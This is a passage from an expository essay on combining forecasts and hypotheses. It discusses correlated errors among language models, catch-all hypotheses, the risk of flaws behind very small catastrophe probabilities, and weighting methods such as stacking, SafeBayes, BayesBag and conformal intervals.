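*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports an even stronger pattern. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. In both studies, voting rarely improved on the best model:

| Task | Models | Majority vote correct | Best single model correct |
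|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, first set | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence pairs, second set | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing the better explanation | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Colombian law | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% |

The comparison is a little unfair to voting because the last column shows the model that turned out to be best, and a user may not know beforehand which model that is.

Numerical estimates show the effect of shared bias more clearly. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) tested 15 fairly small models on 529 questions that call for rough estimates of quantities, and measured errors in powers of ten. Averaging thirty answers from the same model reduced its error by a median of only 1.7%. The reduction would have been at least 74% if the answers had scattered around the truth on each question.

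The thirty answers to any one question were independent, but they scattered around the wrong value. Every model tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones, but this explained only about a sixth of the error that a model's answers shared. Across all the questions, answers from different models had a correlation of 0.59, so thirty of them were worth about 1.65 independent ones. Fortuna and Bertalanič also let the models see each other's answers and revise their own over three rounds. This reduced the spread of the answers by 93% but left the shared error unchanged, so anyone who judged the answers by their agreement would have become far more confident without good reason.

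Choosing more varied models helps to a limited extent. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept the same false claim. If their error rates are p₁ and p₂ and their errors have a correlation of r, the rate is:

p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept 4% of false claims. A correlation of 0.36 between their errors raises this to 9.8%, and a correlation of 0.26 raises it to 8.2%. Gorbett and colleagues read models' verdicts from their internal activity and found that pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the verdicts, shared errors rose slightly.

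A company name may be a poor guide to how a model works. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, instead measured how well the texts of two models compress together, after allowing for length and the frequency of characters. They then used this to pick varied groups of five models, whose majority votes gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than the votes of equally capable groups.

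Pairwise correlations also do not determine how often all the models are wrong together. Suppose three models are each wrong on half of the questions, and their errors are uncorrelated in every pair. If the number of wrong models on each question is always zero or two, with every such combination equally likely, then all three are never wrong together. If the number is always one or three, again with every combination equally likely, then all three are wrong on a quarter of the questions.

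Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 language models, including some of the strongest available in mid-2026, all failed on the same 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. The 5.2% figure comes from only 17 problems, so it is rough. No vote or other method of choosing among the models' answers could have been right on those problems, because no model gave the correct answer.

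### Forecasts outside the range of the list

A mixture's probability for an event is a weighted average of its members' probabilities, so it can't be lower than the lowest of them or higher than the highest. If three hypotheses give an event probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, no set of weights will produce a forecast of 0.6.

If the event happens 60% of the time, the weight will concentrate on the hypothesis of 0.3, and the forecaster will keep scoring an average of 0.19 nats per trial worse than someone who knows the true rate. Extremizing can push a forecast outside the range of the hypotheses, but it is suited to combining forecasters who have separate evidence, not rival hypotheses about the same data.

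The gap between 0.3 and 0.6 will become obvious after enough trials. The gap matters more when the event is rare and disastrous, because the forecaster can't wait for enough trials to see it.

### A calculated risk of one in a billion

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, imagine a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure assumes that the report's argument is sound. A reader who wants the probability of the catastrophe itself also has to consider the possibility of a flaw:

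P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose the chance of a flaw is one in a thousand, and the chance of catastrophe given a flaw is also one in a thousand. The first term is then about one in a billion and the second is one in a million. The total is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw, which the report left out.

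Ord and colleagues think one in a thousand is, if anything, a low estimate for the chance of a flaw. They cite a study suggesting that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every paper got as much scrutiny as those in leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Errors also occur when the stakes are high. In 1954, the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium.

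Their main case is the safety of particle colliders. One analysis had estimated that an accelerator at Brookhaven had less than a two in a billion chance per year of producing a dangerous form of matter. The argument took about 30 steps, so even a one in ten thousand chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of a flaw somewhere. After the accelerator had run for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom found a flaw. The analysis relied partly on the Earth's survival so far, but if the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would be here to observe it. They corrected for this and found no larger danger, putting the risk below one in a trillion per year.

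The disputes over the Large Hadron Collider involved even smaller numbers. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), one of the physicists who assessed the collider's safety spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. It seems unlikely that any argument is reliable enough to justify such a figure as the final estimate.

Ord and colleagues argue that if an estimate of one in a billion is flawed, nearly any alternative is higher, because there is almost no room below that figure. With an ordinary probability, a flaw could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower. They also argue that their reasoning doesn't forbid everything, even though nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Without any known mechanism, not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the two risks cancel.

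The weakest part of the calculation is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. Changing it from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers the total to two in a billion, while changing it to one in ten raises the total to one in ten thousand. Ord and colleagues concede that we have very little idea what this number should be. I think they show convincingly that the report's figure is not the final probability, but they don't supply a replacement.

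A second argument for safety can reduce the remaining risk if the two don't share flaws. Suppose each has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and either one, if sound, establishes the one in a billion figure. If their flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the total risk falls to about two in a billion. If the flaws have a correlation of only 0.1, the chance that both are flawed is about one in ten thousand, and the total risk is about one in ten million. Two safety arguments based on the same physical theory may therefore give much less protection than they seem to.

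### Reserving probability for the unforeseen

The case of a flawed argument is an example of a catch-all hypothesis, the hypothesis that every other hypothesis on the list is false. The philosopher Abner Shimony proposed in 1970 that scientists always include one and give it a substantial prior probability. If someone later thinks of a new theory, it can take its prior probability from the catch-all.

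A simple catch-all hypothesis works well alongside the three hypotheses that the event's rate is 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. Suppose the forecaster gives each of the three a prior weight of 0.3 and gives the remaining 0.1 to a catch-all under which every rate between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. Suppose also that the event then happens in 60% of the trials.

| Trials | Events | Weight of the catch-all | Forecast with it | Forecast without it |
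|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 6 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| 20 | 12 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.30 |

Reserving a tenth of the prior for this protection adds at most ln(1/0.9), or about 0.11 nats, to the forecaster's total log score, however long she continues. This follows from the same argument that limits a mixture's total loss.

The catch-all in this example allows for an unexpected rate but not for a rate that changes over time or events that come in clusters, so it isn't a true catch-all. A true catch-all is only the statement that something else is true, which makes no definite predictions. The forecaster therefore can't say how probable it makes her data, and she needs that probability to apply Bayes' rule. Without it, the six events in ten trials are compatible with any posterior weight on the catch-all from zero to 99.9%.

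Wesley Salmon made this objection in 1990, arguing that we would have to foresee the course of science to know how well an unknown theory predicts the evidence. He proposed comparing only the specific hypotheses with each other, because the catch-all drops out of the ratio of two posterior weights. This is enough for someone who wants to know whether 0.3 is better supported than 0.2, but it doesn't give her a forecast.

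Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn developed a more formal answer in 2016, called open-minded Bayesianism. In one version, the forecaster keeps the catch-all in her equations but leaves its prior and its predictions as unknown symbols. In another, she leaves it out and states every probability as conditional on the truth being among her listed hypotheses. When a new hypothesis turns up, she gives it part of the catch-all's prior, works out how probable it makes the old data, and keeps the relative probabilities of the old hypotheses unchanged.

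Suppose our forecaster thinks of a rate of 0.6 after seeing six events in ten trials, and gives it half of the catch-all's original prior of 0.1. The new hypothesis then has about as much posterior weight as the three old ones together. This is a sensible way to credit a new theory for explaining old data, but she chose 0.6 because it fits those data, and she could still give it too high a prior. The philosopher John Earman raised the opposite worry in 1992. If the prior for each new theory comes out of what remains of the catch-all, later theories may start with priors so low that they can hardly recover.

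These replies clarify the forecaster's position but don't give her a probability for the catch-all hypothesis. If she has to act, she can try a range of probabilities, or use a worst-case rule that doesn't need one.

In a similar debate on the internet forum LessWrong, Scott Alexander wrote a 2010 post distinguishing the confidence that an argument gives from the confidence one should have after allowing that the argument may be wrong. He imagined an election model that gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning. Most people would be less sure, because election models sometimes fail. One objection is that the model might equally be too cautious. Alexander answered that without the model one would start near 50%, so doubting it should move the forecast back toward 50%.

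Lotteries seem to be a counterexample. Ord and colleagues cite Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that running a lottery requires correctly predicting probabilities below one in a million. Suppose one of ten million tickets wins, and there is a one in a thousand chance that we have misunderstood how the draw works. The draw may then favour some tickets, but the chances of all ten million must still add up to one. Unless we have some reason to single out our own ticket, its chance remains one in ten million.

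Doubt about an argument raises a tiny probability only if that argument was keeping it tiny. If the collider analysis is flawed, little else limits the risk to one in a billion. But if our theory of the lottery is flawed, we still know that there are ten million tickets and one winner.

### Looking for a missing hypothesis

A forecaster can check whether her data would be surprising under every hypothesis on her list. With rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, she might decide to look for a new hypothesis if the number of events is so high that even 0.3 would produce it less than 5% of the time. The table shows how often this check succeeds when the true rate is missing from the list:

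| Trials | Events needed | Detected if the true rate is 0.4 | Detected if the true rate is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 9% | 34% |
| 10 | 6 | 17% | 63% |
| 20 | 10 | 24% | 87% |
| 100 | 39 | 62% | nearly 100% |

With few data, the check usually misses small errors, so passing it after five or ten trials is weak evidence that the list of hypotheses is complete. Like the ordinary calibration check in Dawid's example, it can also miss dependence between trials.

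Another option is to look for contradictions, which doesn't require knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues asked models to judge pairs of opposite claims, such as that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. If two models both accept both claims, they must share an error. After the researchers corrected for a tendency to say yes, this check certified between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' text answers, depending on the dataset. It missed cases in which a model accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, because those answers are consistent with each other, as a forecaster's can be even when all its hypotheses are wrong.

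Climate researchers sometimes treat one model as the real world. They fit the weights of the remaining models to its simulated past and see how well the weighted average predicts its simulated future. This lets them test long-range predictions without waiting for real observations. But Abramowitz and colleagues warn that biases common to all the models make them agree with each other more than with reality. A weighting method that fails this test is probably bad, but one that passes may still be wrong about the real climate because of something all the models leave out.

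For rare catastrophes, Ord and colleagues recommend checking what the same theory predicts about smaller and more common accidents. They also suggest having other people repeat the calculations independently and having a separate team try to show that the danger is real. These checks are useful because the absence of a catastrophe provides little information. Suppose the chance that a safety argument is flawed is one in a thousand, and a flaw would mean a one in a thousand risk of disaster each year. Ten years without a disaster would lower the chance of a flaw by only about 1%, from 0.00100 to 0.00099.

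## Ways of weighting hypotheses that keep the spread when it is needed

A forecaster who suspects that all her hypotheses are wrong can change how she weights them, even if she can't think of a better one. Bayes' rule gives more weight to hypotheses that score well individually. With enough data it usually puts nearly all the weight on one of them, as it did with the fair coin and the hypotheses of 0.4 and 0.6. Most of the proposed remedies either choose the weights that give the best-scoring average or make the weights respond less strongly to the data.

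### Scoring the hypotheses or scoring their average

McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, compare two quantities that a forecaster could minimise when she chooses her weights. Write w for her prior weights, q for her new weights, P for the probability that a hypothesis gives to an observation x, and D(q, w) for the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the new weights from the prior ones. With n observations i and hypotheses k, the two quantities are:

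Bayes' rule: (1/n) Σᵢ Σₖ qₖ × [−ln Pₖ(xᵢ)] + D(q, w)/n

Predictively oriented weights: (1/n) Σᵢ −ln[Σₖ qₖ × Pₖ(xᵢ)] + D(q, w)/n

The two formulas differ only in the order of the averaging and the logarithm. The first scores each hypothesis separately and then averages the penalties, while the second averages the forecasts and then scores the result. In both, the last term pulls the weights towards the prior and fades as data accumulate.

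Suppose the coin lands heads 520 times in 1,000 tosses, and the hypotheses are again 0.4 and 0.6. Their average penalties are 0.7217 and 0.7054 nats. Under the first formula, each equal shift of weight from 0.4 to 0.6 lowers the total by the same amount, so the forecaster should shift weight until almost none is left on 0.4. Moving from equal weights to all the weight on 0.6 lowers the average penalty by 0.0081 nats, while the prior term adds only 0.0007.

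Under the second formula, she wants the mixture's forecast to be close to the observed frequency of 0.52. Giving the 0.6 hypothesis a weight of 0.6 achieves this, and any further shift in weight makes the forecast worse. If the coin is fair and she keeps tossing it, the weights will settle at one half each.

Masegosa (2019), in *Learning under Model Misspecification*, explains the same contrast with Jensen's inequality, which implies that the average penalty of several forecasts is never lower than the penalty of their average. Bayes' rule therefore minimises an upper limit on the penalty the forecaster cares about. The gap between the limit and the penalty depends on how much the hypotheses disagree, and Bayes' rule does not favour disagreement. Masegosa proves that, with unlimited data, minimising the limit and minimising the penalty have the same solution only if the best single hypothesis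 predicts at least as well as any mixture.

That condition holds when one hypothesis is true, but it can also hold when all of them are false. If the coin's real chance of heads is 0.7, no mixture of 0.4 and 0.6 predicts better than 0.6 alone, so both objectives put all the weight on 0.6. The second objective keeps a lasting spread only if the hypotheses err in different directions and a mixture can use this to predict better. So if the spread disappears, a forecaster can't conclude that the remaining hypothesis is true.

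McLatchie and colleagues interpret each of these weights as roughly the share of the data that its hypothesis describes best. A weight of 0.6 therefore doesn't mean that the hypothesis has a 60% probability of being true, and it doesn't directly show which hypothesis to believe.

### Tests of predictively oriented weights

In one test, McLatchie and colleagues generated 1,000 points on a square divided into four quarters. Points in one quarter were always in class 0, those in the opposite quarter were always in class 1, and those in the other two were randomly assigned to either class with equal probability. Each hypothesis was a logistic regression, which draws one straight boundary between the classes. Bayesian averaging settled on a single boundary and was overconfident in the two random quarters. The predictively oriented average kept several boundaries, and its predictions were close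 to the true probabilities.

They also fitted about 78,000 measurements of galaxies and quasars, predicting each object's redshift (a measure of how much its light has stretched) from its colours. The data had a long tail that the regression could not reproduce. The Bayesian intervals were overconfident at levels above 90%, and the predictively oriented ones had much better coverage.

A third example modelled success as a function of distance for 5,988 putts by professional golfers. The new weights had two peaks, which McLatchie and colleagues suggest could reflect two groups of golfers. However, each record contains only a distance and whether the ball went in. One group whose success falls with distance along a non-logistic curve can give exactly the same probabilities as two groups, so the two explanations can't be distinguished using these data. The two peaks do show that a single logistic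 curve fits badly.

When one hypothesis is true, the predictively oriented forecast can do worse than the standard one, but McLatchie and colleagues prove that the difference shrinks at least as fast as log(n)/√n, up to a constant. The theorem does not give the constant, so the bound is of little use with ten observations. In the theory, the data's influence also grows with √n instead of n, which keeps the weights closer to the prior. With 520 heads in 1,000 tosses and a factor of exactly √n, the weight on a heads probability of 0.6 is 0.56 instead of 0.60.

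Their proof of calibration requires some mixture of the hypotheses to match the true process exactly. If none does, an error remains however much data the forecaster collects. Their smallest real dataset, on house prices in 506 districts of Boston, was also much larger than the samples available to a forecaster with few data.

Computation has been another obstacle, because the forecaster can't update these weights one observation at a time and has to solve the whole problem again when new data arrive. McLatchie, Sharrock and colleagues (2026), in *Gibbs representations of predictively oriented posteriors*, make the computation easier by replacing the continuous spread of parameter values with a fixed number of copies of the model, scored together by their average forecast. Forecasters can then use ordinary sampling software. The approximation adds an error proportional to one divided by the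 number of copies, so adding copies reduces it.

### Stacking

Stacking also aims for the best average, but without a prior on the weights. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017) extended it from point forecasts to whole distributions. The forecaster leaves out one observation, fits every model to the rest and notes the probability each model gives to the missing value. She repeats this for every observation, then chooses the non-negative weights, summing to one, that give the averaged forecast the best total log score on the left-out values.

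Leaving observations out matters because a flexible model can fit its own data very closely. Refitting each model once per observation is slow, so Yao and colleagues fit each model once and reweight the sampled parameter values to approximate the fit without a given observation. A diagnostic shows where this approximation is unreliable, and in those cases they refit the model without the observation.

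The simplest test compared Bayesian averaging with stacking on data from a normal distribution with mean 3.4 and variance 1. The eight candidates had the same variance and means of 1 through 8. As the sample grew, Bayesian averaging put all its weight on the candidate with mean 3, whose divergence from the truth is 0.08 nats. Stacking combined neighbouring candidates, and a mixture of those with means 3 and 4 can reduce the divergence to about 0.01 nats. Across samples of 3 to 200, stacking had the better log score except at the smallest sizes.

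Stacking also handles near-copies more simply than a dilution prior does. When Yao and colleagues added more copies of the candidate with mean 4 to a problem with 15 observations, the Bayesian average moved towards that candidate and predicted worse. The stacked forecast stayed the same, apart from small numerical differences, because mixing in copies cannot produce any new forecasts.

Yao and colleagues then tested regressions on 15 predictors, with samples of 5 to 200. In the first test, each model used only one predictor, so all of them were wrong, and stacking generally predicted best even in small samples. In the second, the candidate models included the true one. With plenty of data, stacking and most of the other methods found it, but Bayesian averaging did not, which they attribute to the priors on the models' parameters. Stacking was unstable in this test when the sample was extremely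 small.

The instability comes from the left-out scores, which are noisy estimates when there are few observations. Yao and colleagues found them poor when there were fewer than five observations per parameter. By that rule, the degree-6 polynomial in the extrapolation study, which has seven coefficients, would need about 35 points instead of the ten it had.

The original bag of coins shows what a forecaster gives up by having no prior. It holds equal numbers of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 coins, and she sees three tosses. These hypotheses have no parameters to fit, so stacking simply moves the forecast as close as it can to the observed frequency:

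| Heads in three tosses | Stacked forecast of heads | Bayesian forecast | Share that land heads next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

The stacked forecasts are overconfident in every row. The prior is too informative to discard when there are only three tosses. With more tosses, the comparison would depend on whether the list of hypotheses is right.

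Yao and colleagues offer a simpler alternative for when computing time is short. It weights each model by the exponential of its total log score on left-out observations, then averages these weights over many random reweightings of the observations. The averaging keeps the weights away from 0 and 1 when a few observations account for a model's lead. When every model was wrong, this method generally did better than ordinary Bayesian averaging but not as well as stacking.

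### Averaging over combinations

Another approach keeps Bayes' rule but changes what counts as a hypothesis. Monteith, Carroll and colleagues (2011), in *Turning Bayesian Model Averaging Into Bayesian Model Combination*, treat each possible set of weights as a hypothesis. The forecaster generates many sets of weights, calculates how well each weighted combination explains the data, and averages the combinations according to their posterior probabilities. The better version of the method then generates new sets close to the most successful ones and repeats the process.

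They illustrate the problem with two classifiers that get 95 and 94 cases right out of 100. If each classifier's assumed error rate equals its observed error rate, Bayesian averaging gives the first about 17 times as much weight as the second because of a single case. When the hypotheses are combinations of classifiers, one error can't have this effect, because many combinations that use both will fit almost equally well.

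Monteith and colleagues compared the methods on 50 classification datasets:

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Bayesian model averaging | 81.64% |
| A single decision tree | 82.37% |
| Bagging (equal votes by trees fitted to resampled data) | 82.79% |
| Boosting (trees trained in sequence on earlier errors) | 83.62% |
| Bayesian model combination | 84.02% |

Bayesian averaging did worse than a single tree, which supports Minka's argument that it is a poor method for combining models. Combination did only slightly better than boosting, and these results measure accuracy, which doesn't show whether the probabilities were calibrated.

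The drawback is a larger set of hypotheses. If the forecaster spreads her prior evenly over every way of combining two hypotheses, her total loss relative to the true one has no fixed limit. It grows with the logarithm of the number of observations, as it does with Laplace's rule.

### Letting the data count for less

A forecaster can also make Bayes' rule update more slowly by raising the probability of the data under each hypothesis to a power below one, called the learning rate. With a rate of 1/4, four tosses move the weights as much as one toss normally would. If two hypotheses put the probability of heads at 0.8 and 0.2 and start at even odds, seven heads in ten tosses make the odds 4 to 1 in favor of 0.8, instead of 256 to 1.

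The SafeBayes method of Grünwald and van Ommen chooses the learning rate from the data. It tries 25 rates between 1 and 1/256. For each rate, the forecaster goes through the observations in order and calculates the weights from those seen so far. She then records the penalty she would expect on the next observation if she picked one hypothesis at random according to these weights. The method selects the rate with the smallest total penalty.

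She has to judge each rate by the penalty of a randomly picked hypothesis, because that exposes bad models that the mixture's penalty can hide. In their regression example, the mixture's log score was excellent despite its bad weights, so judging rates by that score would have led her back to a rate near 1.

SafeBayes was tested on the regression data with "easy" points at zero, using up to 50 predictors and then up to 100. It quickly found the right number of predictors and had a far lower squared error than standard Bayesian averaging. It needed about twice as many observations as it did on data that fitted the models, which is reasonable because half the points carried almost no information. Unlike standard averaging, it was hardly affected by the extra 50 useless predictors. When the models were correct, SafeBayes did slightly worse than standard averaging. In small samples it tended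 to choose models that were too simple.

Masegosa objects that SafeBayes is meant to concentrate the weights on the single best hypothesis, and argues that this concentration is the main reason Bayesian averages predict badly when every hypothesis is wrong. The two papers have partly different goals, since Grünwald and van Ommen designed SafeBayes for point forecasts, not the log score.

Masegosa's objection is convincing for the fair coin, because a fixed lower rate delays the false certainty but does not prevent it. At a rate of 1/4, the numbers of heads and tails have to differ by 46, instead of 12, before 0.4 or 0.6 gets 99% of the weight. Random differences grow with the square root of the number of tosses, so this typically takes about 15 times as many tosses.

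### Averaging over resampled datasets

*BayesBag* averages the hypotheses' posterior weights over about 100 resampled datasets. The analyst creates each dataset by drawing observations from the original with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all, and then applies Bayes' rule to it. Biologists tried the idea on evolutionary trees in the early 2000s, and Huggins and Miller (2020) developed its theory in *Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors*.

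If a hypothesis leads only because of a few chance observations, another hypothesis will fit many of the resampled datasets better. With 520 heads in 1,000 tosses, about 10% of resampled datasets have more tails than heads, so BayesBag gives the 0.6 hypothesis a weight of about 0.90, while ordinary Bayes gives it a weight close to 1. Smaller resamples lower the BayesBag weight further, to 0.85 when each has 708 tosses and 0.69 when each has 178.

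Those sizes are 1,000 raised to the powers 0.95 and 0.75. Huggins and Miller recommend 0.95 as the default, and 0.75 when the models clearly fit badly and data are plentiful. They prove that if two models are equally wrong and the dataset is large, full-size resamples give each model a weight that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If the resamples' share of the data instead shrinks toward zero as the dataset grows, but not too fast, each weight settles at one half.

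Simulations comparing BayesBag with ordinary Bayes used sample sizes from 50 to 50,000 and ten correlated predictors. The outcome depended on the cube of one predictor, but the models were linear and could use at most two predictors. Two different pairs of predictors were tied for best. In large samples, ordinary Bayes put all its weight on one pair or the other, with equal probability. BayesBag split the weight between them, more consistently when the resamples were smaller. When one of the candidate models was true, BayesBag's probabilities were slightly too conservative at the default resample size and much more so with small resamples.

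Huggins and Miller also reconstructed the evolutionary tree of 13 whale species and the hippopotamus from 10,605 positions in their DNA. They used five models of evolution, found the set of trees that held 99% of the probability under each, and measured how much these sets overlapped. With ordinary Bayes, the simplest model's set had no overlap with those of three other models and 0.2% overlap with the fourth. With BayesBag, every pair of sets overlapped, typically by 30% to 50%.

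Overlap alone could mean that BayesBag spreads its probability over too many trees, so Huggins and Miller checked the two trees favoured by the most flexible DNA model. BayesBag still gave them substantial probability under all the DNA models. This makes the results more reproducible, but nobody knows the true tree for certain, so the comparison can't show that the probabilities are calibrated.

### Switching between hypotheses

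The best hypothesis may also change as data accumulate. A simple model often predicts better at first because a complex one has more parameters to estimate, but the complex model may overtake it later. Bayesian averaging is slow to shift weight to the complex model when this happens. If the complex model falls 20 nats behind over the first 100 observations and then gains 0.2 nats on the simple one with each new observation, their weights become equal only after another 100 observations.

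Tim van Erven and colleagues proposed averaging over schedules instead, such as "use the simple model for 100 observations, then the complex one". In a basic version, the forecaster adds one step after each update, moving a small share of every hypothesis's weight to the others. With two hypotheses and a 1% share, neither weight can fall below 1%, so a hypothesis that starts to do well can recover quickly.

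The usual limit of ln(1/w) also applies to schedules, with w now the prior weight of a schedule. A schedule of 200 observations with one switch has a prior weight of ½ × 0.01 × 0.99¹⁹⁸, so the forecaster loses at most 7.3 nats to it. In the example above, the best schedule beats both models by 20 nats, so switching beats them by at least 12.7. If one hypothesis is best throughout, she can lose up to 2.7 nats to it, compared with 0.7 for an ordinary mixture. The 2.7-nat limit grows by 0.01 nats with each further observation unless she moves smaller shares as time goes on.

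Allowing for a switch is therefore worthwhile only if the switch gains several nats, which rarely happens within ten observations. With few data, the main benefit of allowing for one is that it keeps every weight from getting too close to zero.

### The same ten tosses under each method

Most of the experiments above did not use very small samples. A calculation with two hypotheses about a coin's probability of heads, 0.2 and 0.8, gives some idea of how the methods compare when data are that few. The last two columns of the table show the expected extra log score on the next toss after seven heads in ten, first if the coin is fair and then if its probability of heads is 0.8. The learning rate is fixed at 1/4, BayesBag uses full-size resamples, and the predictively oriented weights follow the formula at the start of this section.

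| Method | Forecast after 3 heads in 3 | Forecast after 7 heads in 10 | Extra penalty if fair (nats) | Extra penalty if 0.8 (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| BayesBag | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Stacking | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Learning rate of 1/4 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Predictively oriented | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Average over combinations | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
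| Equal weights | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.19 |

After three heads, BayesBag and stacking don't protect against overconfidence. Every resample of three heads is three heads, so BayesBag gives the same answer as Bayes' rule, and stacking goes all the way to 0.8. The other methods give less extreme answers because they have a prior on the weights or make the data count for less.

After ten tosses, all five remedies lose some accuracy if 0.8 is true but reduce the loss if the coin is fair. The tosses favour 0.8 over a fair coin by only 1.7 to 1. If the forecaster had considered the two equally likely beforehand, her expected loss would be about 0.05 nats under any of the five remedies, compared with 0.08 under Bayes' rule and 0.12 with equal weights. Bayes' rule would do just as well if she had thought to add 0.5 to her list.

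### When equal weights are hard to beat

Estimating weights from past performance also adds error. Dormann and colleagues point out that theorems about the benefits of averaging often assume that the best weights are known. When the analyst must estimate them, the average may do no better than one with equal weights, and can do worse than a single model.

When two unbiased forecasts are averaged, the expected squared error rises with the square of the distance between the chosen weight and the best one. An unbiased estimate of the best weight typically misses it by about the estimate's standard error, so equal weights give a lower expected error whenever the best weight differs from one half by less than that standard error.

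For example, suppose two independent forecasts have error variances of 1 and 1.5. The best weight on the first is 0.6, which gives the average a variance of 0.60. Equal weights give 0.625, so estimating the weights can reduce the variance by at most 4%. An estimated weight with a standard error of 0.2 gives 0.70, which is worse than equal weights. If the second forecast has a variance of 4, the best weight on the first is 0.8. Equal weights then give 1.25, which is worse than using the first forecast alone, and an estimated weight with the same standard error gives 1.00.

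The number of forecasts matters too. If an analyst chooses the weights of K forecasts by least squares on n past cases, and the errors are normal, the expected squared error exceeds the best possible by a fraction of (K − 1)/(n − K). This excess is 12.5% for two forecasts and ten cases, and 50% for four forecasts and ten cases. For twenty forecasts and thirty cases, the expected squared error is nearly three times the best possible. Ruling out negative weights, as stacking usually does, reduces the excess.

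Equal weights count bad models as much as good ones. Dormann and colleagues conclude that estimated weights are typically better when the list contains many bad models, and that no method is best in general.

Equal weighting and stacking both have trouble with statistical models written by a language model. The language model can produce candidates much faster than anyone can collect data, and some of them will probably be poor, so equal weights are risky. *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings* (2026) proposes stacking such models, which keeps near-copies from gaining influence just by being numerous. But stacking a hundred candidates on twenty observations would leave the weights almost undetermined. An analyst with so few data would probably do better to discard the obviously bad candidates and average the rest equally.

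### Intervals from past errors

Better weights do not guarantee intervals with the right coverage. Dormann and colleagues found that intervals for averaged predictions vary greatly between methods and seldom reach their stated coverage. They recommend judging the uncertainty by cross-validation, which uses errors on data left out of the fitting.

Conformal prediction turns such errors into intervals with a guarantee. The forecaster sets aside some calibration cases and uses the rest to fit the models and choose the weights. She then forecasts each calibration case and records the size of the error. For a new case, the interval extends above and below the averaged forecast by one of the largest recorded errors.

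The guarantee holds as long as the calibration cases and the new case are equally likely to come in any order. With n calibration cases, the new error is then equally likely to have any of the n + 1 ranks by size. It has a 1/(n + 1) chance of being the largest, so an interval that extends on each side of the prediction by the largest error among the calibration cases covers the new outcome with probability at least n/(n + 1).

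For 95% coverage, the forecaster needs at least 19 calibration cases, because 19/20 is 0.95. With ten she can guarantee only 91%, and with three only 75%. A 99% interval needs 99 cases. By contrast, the forecaster with three measurements got exactly 95% coverage from a Student t distribution, because she assumed that the measurements were normally distributed. A forecaster who assumes no particular shape needs more data to guarantee the same coverage.

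The forecaster must also set the 19 cases aside from the available data. With 30 observations, that leaves only 11 for fitting the models and choosing the weights, so the average will be less accurate and the intervals wider. Equal weights have a further advantage in such a small sample because choosing them requires no data.

The 95% is an average over all the calibration sets she might have drawn. With 19 cases, the width depends only on the largest error, and she may have drawn an unusually easy set. If the errors vary continuously, her intervals have about a one in seven chance of having long-run coverage below 90%. Setting aside more cases makes this less likely.

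The guarantee also applies to all new cases together, not to each kind of case. If nine tenths of cases are easy and one tenth are hard, the intervals could cover all the easy ones and only half of the hard ones, and still contain 95% of outcomes overall. The guarantee fails if the new cases differ from the old ones, as in extrapolation beyond the range of the data.

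## Decisions that an average can mislead

An average over hypotheses can lead to bad decisions even when its weights are good and its intervals are reliable. A mixture's probability usually describes one event, such as a fire the next time someone runs a machine, but many decisions depend on several events together or on how much the hypotheses disagree. A conservative forecast can therefore lead someone to act incautiously, as when the mixture made a 25-cent bet on tails look worth taking, or to refuse a risk that she should take.

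### Two situations with the same 1%

Suppose a company can run a new machine up to 100 times, and its forecast gives a 1% chance that the first run will start a fire. In the first situation, every hypothesis gives each run an independent 1% chance of fire. In the second, the company gives 1% weight to the hypothesis that a design flaw makes every run start a fire, and all its other hypotheses rule fires out.

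| | Every hypothesis gives 1% | One hypothesis, with weight 1%, makes fire certain |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of fire on the first run | 1% | 1% |
| Expected fires in 100 runs | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one fire in 100 runs | 63% | 1% |
| Chance of fire on the second run if the first is safe | 1% | 0% |

In the second situation, one safe run settles the matter. In the first, it teaches the company nothing.

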